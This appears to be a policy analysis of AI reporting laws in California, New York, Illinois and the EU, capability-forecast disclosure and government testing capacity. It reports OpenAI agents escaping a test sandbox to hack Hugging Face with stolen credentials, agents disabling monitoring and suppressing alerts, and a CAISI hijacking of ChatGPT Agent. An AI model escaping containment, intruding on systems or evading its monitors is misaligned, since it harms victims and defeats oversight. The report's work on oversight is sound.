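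Officials cannot learn much about the next model from a test either. They can compare a new model with the last few and extend the trend, but an outsider can do much the same a month or two later. To make a better prediction, they would need the developer's training plans and capability forecasts.

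## Requiring developers to report by law

Developers choose what to say in a briefing and, in the United States, which unreleased models to submit for testing. A reporting law takes away some of that choice by obliging a company to send officials particular facts by a particular date. Whoever writes one has to settle seven points:

- who must report, which lawmakers often define by training compute and revenue
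- what triggers a report, such as a date in the calendar, the start of training or a safety incident
- what the report must contain
- the deadline, and the moment from which it runs
- which office receives the report
- how much of it the public sees
- the penalty for a late, false or missing report

One bad choice can undo the others. A duty to report incidents within a day achieves little if almost nothing counts as an incident.

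### The first American attempt

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report on frontier models. The 1950 act lets the president gather information from companies whose work matters to national defence. The requirement applied to any developer training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The developer had to describe the training, how it protected the model weights from theft, and the results of its safety tests. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

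In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used these powers to compel developers to report information, including safety test results. It did not publish this information. In September, after a pilot survey earlier that year, the department proposed requiring companies to report every quarter whether they planned to train a model above the threshold in the next six months. Those that did would have 30 days to answer questions from the department.

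The department never finalized that proposal, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Officials collected some answers in 2024, but the quarterly reports never began. How much the government learned is unclear. There may not have been much to report at first, since the research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

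The proposal was well designed for learning about models early, because companies would have reported their plans up to six months ahead. Its legal basis was weak because any president can cancel an executive order. After the order ended, Illinois adopted the same threshold, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. California and New York also adopted it.

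### The laws now on the books

California's law grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, and this led to an expert working group. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and others would check that evidence.

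California's SB 53 followed, taking effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois came third with SB 315, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the signing date as 6 July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

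The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The table compares California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and the EU rules.

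| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Presumed above 10^25 operations |
| First notice of a new model | Public report by release day | Same | Same | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of knowing the model will reach it |
| Incidents to report | Mostly those with deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage | Same definition | Same definition | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights |
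| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Same as New York | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Risks from internal use | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule | Same as New York | No separate summary; a full risk report when the model reaches the market, with updates |
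| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the attorney general | EU AI Office |
| What the state publishes about incidents | Anonymous totals from 2027 | Anonymous totals from 2028 | Anonymous totals from 2029 | No routine publication |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

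Under the state laws, a developer can wait until the day it releases a model to publish its report. Before then, officials would learn about the model only through a summary of internal risks or an incident. Under the EU rule, officials can get notice earlier, during training, and the Code also calls for companies to estimate when they will reach the next level of risk.

The summaries of internal risks also have a gap. A large developer must send California a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that does little assessment will have little to report. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess such risks, though each company writes its own framework.

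Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that SB 53 yields "disclosure of intentions" where proof of capability and compliance is needed. That seems mostly right, though the law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state can penalise a large company for breaking its own framework. Officials would still need a way to detect a false statement, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a developer or test its models.

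Illinois has the strictest checking requirements. From 2028, large developers must pay for a yearly audit by a firm with no financial stake in them, and the auditor can see unredacted documents. But state officials get a redacted copy of the report, so they may know less than the auditor about why a company failed the audit.

New York's law is easier to extend than California's. The new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, and it charges large developers for its running costs. An early draft of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general revise the bill's key definitions, but under the final version only the legislature can change them.

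The penalties in all three states apply only to large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents, but these laws set no fine if it doesn't. For a company just above that threshold, California's maximum fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, compared with 3% under the EU law. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* notes that the original RAISE Act allowed penalties of $10 million, rising to $30 million for later offences.

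SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. An agency that wanted to keep a model secret might therefore be able to do so by contract. California can let companies comply with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, even if the federal reports never reach the state, while New York would still require copies.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, and fine a company that refuses or gives incomplete or misleading answers. It can also evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, and order a company to restrict a model or take it off the market. The Commission can therefore demand information that a company left out of its routine reports, a power that SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services.

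### The Hugging Face intrusion under each law

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of these definitions because the basic facts are public:

- From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI was testing their hacking skill with some of their usual refusals reduced, according to the company's statement in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. The agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and used stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw to get in.
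- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems.
- On 20 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.
- On 21 July, OpenAI announced this publicly.

SB 53 was already in force. OpenAI is clearly a large developer, and the models very probably exceeded the compute threshold, though OpenAI has not published the figures. It is less clear whether the attack was a "critical safety incident", which the law defines in four ways.

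One covers theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights, but only if somebody dies or is injured, which does not fit this case. Another covers loss of control of a model, but it also requires death or injury, and nobody has reported either. The law does not define "loss of control", which could cause trouble in other cases. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to such language in this case, arguing that people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward for a task the models had been told to do.

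The law also covers harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". The attack fits the kinds of event the law lists, which include cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A lawyer could argue that a small harm counts if the same behaviour might have caused a catastrophe, though the more natural reading is that the catastrophe itself has to happen.

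The remaining definition, which does not require any victims, covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It makes an exception for evaluations designed to bring out this behaviour, but the exception probably does not apply here because OpenAI's test was meant to bring out hacking. One could reasonably argue that the escape showed an increased risk, but it is less clear that the agents deceived OpenAI. They used stolen credentials to deceive Hugging Face's servers, not OpenAI. They also worked together through unapproved channels, but using a channel that nobody happened to be watching is different from hiding from a monitor.

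Based on the public facts, OpenAI probably had no duty to report the attack to California. Pho (2026) reached the same conclusion in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and reported that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers the omission a mistake.

The EU duty to report serious incidents was also in force, although the Commission could not yet issue fines. Serious harm to Hugging Face's property might qualify, as might a breach of data protection duties if the agents reached personal data. The Code also sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, but it isn't clear whether this covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on its developer. It is also unclear whether the duty covered the unreleased model, which was not on the European market. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life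 as starting with its main training run, which suggests that some duties apply before release.

| Law | In force in July 2026 | Did the attack qualify? | Report due, counting from 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Probably not, unless the agents deceived OpenAI | 4 August |
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes, but without fines | Unclear | 25 July for a cybersecurity breach; 4 August for harm to property |
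| New York RAISE Act | No | Same doubt as in California | 23 July |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Same doubt as in California | 23 July |

OpenAI's public announcement came before all these deadlines, so a legally required report would not have alerted officials sooner. The longer delay was the nine days between the start of the attack and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were responsible. A shorter deadline would not have shortened that delay, because the reporting period starts only when the company knows. In New York and Illinois, it starts once a company has learned enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which might bring the deadline forward if staff ignored clear signs. But a company that doesn't monitor its agents may never learn enough to form that belief.

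The required report would also have contained little detail. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. OpenAI later published a much more detailed technical report. A state that wants to prevent another attack would need to know what the monitoring missed and whether similar tests were still running.

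A less famous event may fit SB 53 better. In the autumn, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That sounds much closer to using deception to subvert a developer's monitoring, though that depends on what the agents did. The public cannot look up whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

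### California's first year

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a study by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues of how to put SB 53 into practice. It says the law has started to produce evidence that later policy can use, and that it inspired the laws in New York and Illinois. But according to the study, some basic questions remain open more than ten months after the law took effect, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort information about incidents. *Trust but Verify* also concludes that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and that the state needs better ways to evaluate models.

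That is a cautious verdict from people sympathetic to the approach. Singer also helped write the California report that proposed "trust but verify". Since working on the study, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. These connections suggest that the state and the companies recruit from a small pool of experts, though they don't make the findings wrong.

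Nobody outside the state government can yet say how many incidents companies have reported. The first anonymous totals are due in January 2027. A low number could mean that little went wrong, that companies missed problems, or that the definition of an incident excluded them.

The definition probably excluded many incidents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counts at least 80 at OpenAI alone. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework under which it would disclose incidents "even when significance is uncertain". This promise is broader than OpenAI's legal duty, but the company can withdraw it.

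Bonta has had to rely on other laws. He opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September, served a subpoena on OpenAI, and sued the company on 16 November. According to press accounts, he is suing for public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, not for failing to report under SB 53. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* puts the civil penalties he seeks at $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, though it might count them differently. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change its practices.

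Even a subpoena may not produce the facts quickly. The complaint says OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, published a technical report and an independent report, and notified the organisations affected. No court has tested either account, but if Bonta is right, the state spent two months asking for details that a better reporting duty could have required from the start.

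In August, OpenAI itself asked California for a stronger law, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Such monitoring would address the delay before an incident is discovered, which a shorter reporting deadline would not. The requirement would also have covered the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections to stop models from getting around a developer's internal security controls. Legislators should probably accept both proposals and specify which failures of internal controls a company must report.

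On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways of widening incident reports to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations came out on 18 November. They include wider incident reporting, independent testing during as well as after training, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature would still have to turn them into law.

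### Proposals for a federal duty

In mid-November Congress was still debating what to require. Reuters mentions a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Senate bill described earlier, would go further by giving the Energy Department access to the models. An audit would give officials an outsider's judgement without access to the model, while the Energy Department would need its own experts to evaluate the models it received.

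Congress could also write the quarterly notices of 2024 into a statute. This would fill the largest gap in the state laws, which require no notice before a model's release, and a later president could not cancel the notices without Congress. Officials would learn little about what a model can do, since a company reporting its plans for the next six months may not have begun training, but they would learn which developers to question and when.

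In September, the legislators who wrote the three state laws, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, called on AI companies to negotiate a common limit on the pace of development, with independent verification (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). They said the agreement should not replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Such an agreement might give outsiders better information than any current state law, provided the companies let the verifiers see unreleased models.

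The White House has opposed state rules, and IAPP describes an executive order that sought to limit them through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. A federal law could replace the state requirements with stronger ones or with almost none, so a developer that asks for a single national standard may want either.

### The case against mandatory reports

Opponents of Biden's order argued that it stretched the Defense Production Act beyond its purpose, and the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation. The legal objection has some force against an executive order, but much less against a new statute. The cost of the current duties also looks small for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, since they mostly have to summarise work they have already done. Outside audits and mandatory monitoring would cost more.

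Another objection is that legislators don't yet know which rules work and may lock in bad ones. The Carnegie study treats this as a serious concern but notes that waiting could leave society exposed. Requiring reports is a sensible response because it gives legislators the evidence they lack, and a bad reporting form is easier to replace than a bad safety standard. The objection is stronger against rules that dictate how companies must build or test their models.

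Companies also complain about facing different rules in different states. So far, the three state laws share the same compute threshold and, almost word for word, the same definition of an incident. A company that meets the 72-hour deadline will usually meet California's 15-day deadline as well. But New York and Illinois copied California's definition, which probably did not cover the most important incident of 2026. If California widens its definition, the laws will differ unless New York and Illinois do the same.

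Confidentiality is harder to get right. A file of incident reports from every frontier developer would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and in California an emergency agency is responsible for protecting it. SB 53 allows only staff with a specific need to see reports on internal use. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials acted on a report, and anonymized yearly totals will give them little information.

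The most serious objection is that a report can become evidence against the company that files it. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure about agents that could disable monitoring. Companies' lawyers will notice this, and they may advise that the next ambiguous event does not meet the definition of a reportable incident. The maximum fine for not reporting, $1 million, may be far less than the company would lose in a lawsuit. The protection from liability that Mulani and Whittlestone suggested would reduce the legal risk of reporting honestly, and officials could still use evidence from other sources. But a company might then report an incident early mainly to protect itself, and people harmed by its models could find it harder to prove their case.

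## Requiring developers to disclose their own capability forecasts

A capability forecast is a developer's own dated estimate of when its models will reach a stated ability, and it may concern models that nobody has trained yet. A second tester can repeat a test on an existing model, but officials can't verify a forecast when they receive it. As with other unverifiable claims, the company may make it less precise if it wants a particular response from officials. They can still examine the forecast's assumptions and later check whether it came true.

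Governments need forecasts because preparation takes time. Karnofsky (2025) accepts in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that it is hard to regulate a technology that doesn't exist yet, but warns that a risk may already be too high by the time people understand it well. If a government needs 18 months to pass a law and hire people to enforce it, a test result that arrives a month before release comes 17 months too late for the government to be ready.

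### What developers know about their next models

Developers make some predictions before they start an expensive training run. To predict GPT-4's loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next piece of text, OpenAI trained much smaller models and fitted a curve to their results:

*L* = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, and the company estimates *a*, *b* and *c* from the small models. Because *b* is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows, and *c* is the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI reported in 2023 that this method had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The curve does not show which skills the model will have at that loss.

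Developers also have research roadmaps, which list the methods they hope to try, and computing plans, which show when new chips will arrive and how large the next training run will be. The computing plans are probably the most reliable evidence, since companies have to order chips well in advance. A company with written danger thresholds may also estimate when its models will cross them.

### The EU's timeline estimates

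The European Union already asks for such estimates. Under the Code of Practice's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), each signatory defines tiers of risk and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. METR's sample safety framework (2025) includes such estimates.

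The estimate is part of the company's own framework. The EU AI Office gets an unredacted copy of the framework within five working days of the company confirming it. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce the risk. The Code does not entitle other governments to a copy.

Each company defines its own tiers, so two companies' estimates may refer to different dangers. A company that has reached its top tier may have nothing left to estimate. OpenAI has rated Astra "Critical", the highest level on its cybersecurity scale, so if it uses the same scale in Europe, it would have to add a higher tier before it could forecast anything about hacking. The Code also doesn't require anyone to check later how accurate the estimates were.

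The Commission has discussed improvements with the companies that signed the Code. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the Commission wants the companies to use structured forecasting methods and may combine their forecasts into one for the whole industry. A combined forecast would protect each company's plans. But if one company were a year ahead of the others, an average would hide that lead, which is what officials would most need to know about.

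### Proposals in the United States

American law has no equivalent. Neither the Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 rule nor the three state laws include a requirement that companies disclose when they expect to reach a given ability. The federal bills under debate in November 2026 focused on audits and access.

In October 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball jointly proposed transparency rules in Time magazine, despite having very different views of regulation. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI that spring because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly, while Ball was a policy researcher who had opposed California's SB 1047. They wanted developers to disclose major new capabilities when they first observed them, publish the goals they train models to follow and their arguments for why the models are safe, and protect whistleblowers.

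If developers reported a capability while the model was still inside the company, officials would learn of it earlier than they do under the state laws. But the report would still describe an existing model, so a legislator who wanted a forecast would also have to ask developers when they expect future capabilities.

### OpenAI's pretraining figures

Where the law doesn't require disclosure, officials depend on what companies volunteer. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

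On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure that the company had tracked privately for years. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports log-perplexity, another name for the loss described above, for several models. Each model reads text that was not in its training data and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower values mean better predictions.

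| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

The percentages are geometric means and assume natural logarithms, the usual choice.

Pachocki says he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be and gives no date for reaching that range. He also writes that "as soon as 2027" the field could "conceivably" see an avalanche of advances in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. No outcome could prove that statement wrong, because "conceivably" doesn't commit him to a probability. OpenAI has therefore published evidence that is useful for forecasting, but no forecast that anyone could score.

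Perplexity also covers only pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although almost three years separate them. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from training after pretraining, especially in reasoning, so an official who watched only perplexity would have missed most of it.

Outsiders can't easily check the figures because the test text is a snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Microsoft has access to the test and used it to score its own MAI-2 Base model at 0.819, but that doesn't confirm OpenAI's scores.

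Comparisons are harder when companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model scores 0.76 with tokens that average four bytes of text, and a rival scores 0.60 with tokens that average three. Dividing each score by ln 2 and by the number of bytes gives 0.27 and 0.29 bits per byte, so the rival is slightly worse despite its lower score per token. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested using bits per byte for this reason.

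Pachocki also proposed that developers agree on a limit, based partly on perplexity, and not cross it until they can monitor AI behaviour better. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters found that the proposal didn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

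### Anthropic's index and roadmaps

Anthropic publishes an estimate of how much of its AI research its own models do. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, its R&D Automation Index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

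Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to do the rating. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company concedes that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that embedded outside evaluators will monitor such figures, but it was still planning to bring them in when it published this set.

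The index is not a forecast either, and its two figures fit very different forecasts. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, Claude will lead 51% of the work in February 2027. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, in which the odds (the share done divided by the share not done) grow by a constant factor. If the February share was 1%, the odds rose from 0.01 to 0.35, a factor of about 35. Another six months of that growth would bring the odds to about 12 and the share to 92%. Anthropic's staff know which tasks still need people and when the next model is due, so they can probably judge which figure is more likely much better than an official can.

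Since February 2026 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, has also provided for a public Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap sets goals for the company's safety work, and Anthropic grades its own progress. Officials would need to read the roadmap alongside a capability forecast. If a safeguard is due in September but the company expects the dangerous ability in June, there would be three months without protection.

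METR has produced the most independent evidence on Anthropic's pace. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers, according to a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR concluded in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times.

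The data on unreleased models made it much harder to argue that the pace of progress had not changed apart from one jump, at Mythos, as someone could have argued from public models alone. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

### A forecast that officials could score

A usable disclosure would need a defined event, the probability that it will happen by each of three dates, the evidence behind those probabilities, and a later score of their accuracy.

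The forecast event has to be defined precisely. Anthropic's scaling policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, and METR's Ajeya Cotra thought, after reading her colleagues' report, that the company had already crossed it. A regulator should not have to argue afterward about whether the event happened. Test scores are more precise, but Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can forecast scores on tests hard enough for future models, because those tests don't exist yet. A practical task that current models fail is probably a better choice.

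Suppose the event is that one of the company's models, released or not, takes control of a government centre's simulated power grid in at least five of ten attempts, with the model's safeguards off and no human help.

As evidence, the company would attach its scaling predictions, results from smaller models and computing plans. It might add some of the measures that Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, such as capital's share of spending on AI research. It should also state its most important assumptions, because the same evidence can support very different conclusions. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had made its staff about four times as productive, and estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessed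 that speeding up staff about fivefold would be enough. An official who accepted the fourfold figure could therefore conclude that a doubling was far away or very close, depending on which estimate they used.

Officials can score a forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event has happened by the specified date and 0 if it hasn't. Suppose two developers file forecasts in January 2027, and each has a model that first passes the test in October.

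| Date | Outcome | Developer A | A's score | Developer B | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2027 | 0 | 10% | 0.01 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 31 December 2027 | 1 | 40% | 0.36 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 30 June 2028 | 1 | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Average | | | 0.15 | | 0.10 |

Zero is a perfect score, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Developer B did better here, but if neither had passed by June 2028, Developer A would have done better, averaging 0.22 to B's 0.60.

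One event is weak evidence of forecasting skill, partly because a single surprise affects all three dates. Officials would need forecasts of many events, and they should also score a simple extrapolation of public trends. If the company's forecasts are no more accurate than the extrapolation, its inside knowledge isn't adding much.

The Brier score rewards honesty, at least on paper. If a company believes that the probability is *p* and reports *q*, its expected score is

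*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²,

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. But a company that believes 40% and reports 80% expects to lose only 0.16, and it may care far more about a defence contract than about its score. The score would have to affect something the company values, such as how much officials rely on its next forecast.

Developers can also influence the outcome by postponing a training run or avoiding the test. Government testers should therefore run the test themselves on the developer's best internal model at each date. If the government delays a model because of a forecast, officials should exclude that forecast rather than count it as a miss.

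### Objections

Forecasts can easily become public relations, since a company about to sell shares may benefit from predicting an astonishing model. Confidential filing would keep the forecasts from investors, but a company could still try to impress the officials who read them. It would help to require the forecast that the company uses for its own planning. Officials could check whether board papers and chip orders are based on the same release date, even though they can't verify that the model will arrive then. It would also help to compare the forecast with what the company tells investors. Anthropic's chief executive has called for slower development, but thezvi notes that the company's share prospectus says the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

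Legal risk pushes companies towards vague language. After Anthropic's share sale, a quiet period limited what it could say until 14 December. thezvi's guess, which is not Anthropic's own explanation, is that new figures might invite lawsuits over why the prospectus had left them out. American law protects many forward-looking statements by listed companies if they carry proper warnings, but not statements made in a first share sale. Legislators could extend similar protection to honest forecasts filed with a regulator, and still penalise a company whose internal documents contradicted its filing.

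A leak could move share prices and help rivals. Charnock and colleagues worry that disclosures could alert competitors to a new training run well before release. McCandlish similarly defended the redactions in METR's report, saying that the causes of the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

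Much of this concern applies more to the evidence than to the forecast. A rival would learn little about how to build the model from "40% by December", though publishing that figure could still move a share price. A regulator could keep the evidence secret and publish the probabilities after a delay, while banning officials who see them early from trading in the shares. OpenAI accepted some competitive disadvantage when it published its perplexity figures, which suggests that companies can reveal more than they usually do without serious harm, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic could safely publish the redacted pages.

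Finally, a company may not have a single forecast, because its staff disagree. Even specialists misjudged the acceleration at Anthropic. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected much of it, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A company could anonymously survey its researchers, including those who work on safety, and file the range of answers along with the median, but managers should not choose who takes part.

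Averaging the answers also helps. If one researcher says 20% and another says 80%, and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.04, an average of 0.34. A combined forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, and lower is better. The average forecast can never score worse than the average of the individual scores, because the Brier score penalizes large errors disproportionately. But officials should still see the full range. A median of 40% could come from answers mostly between 35% and 45%, or from answers running from 5% to 90%. If the range is that wide, officials should prepare for an early arrival as well as a late one.

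## Hiring, secondments, security clearances and inside observers

Access to a model is of little use to a government without people who can interpret what they see. In July 2025 a team at CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The testers found two, but at first thought attackers couldn't exploit either because the product had other protections. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent, which could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team knew about both conventional hacking and AI agents. Testers who knew only one of these subjects might well have reported the flaws as harmless.

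A government can hire such people, borrow them from companies, give company staff clearance to discuss secrets, or rely on observers and employees inside the developers.

### Hiring and keeping experts

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put that at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year government loan, which brings CAISI's total to about $15 million, and puts UK AISI's budget at almost six times that amount. Both comparisons imply a UK AISI budget of between $80 million and $90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

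Government salaries don't explain much of this gap. UK AISI has advertised research posts paying up to £145,000, about the same as the 2025 maximum of $195,200 on the main US federal pay scale. Developers pay experienced researchers far more than either. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that this pay difference makes it hard to recruit testers.

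American posts have also looked less secure. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (March 2025) reported that most of the institute's staff were on probation, which makes them easier to dismiss, and that the institute was bracing for cuts by Musk's government cost-cutting team. Musk's company xAI had signed an agreement to work with the institute, so he had a business interest in an office that his team might cut. The institute survived, partly because members of Congress objected and the industry generally supported it.

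In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre and removed him after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to hostility towards Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and in November the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, was still serving as the centre's acting director.

Other governments could have the same trouble, because many of the people who know how to train frontier models learned it at a developer. US law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their finances, so a recruit with shares in a developer generally has to sell them or avoid work that affects the company. Recruits also know less each month about what their former employer is training.

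### CAISSI's ties to the White House

In June 2026 officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out that month's executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Associated Press found in November that publication had not resumed. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed that in October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director. A White House official said the move was necessary because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

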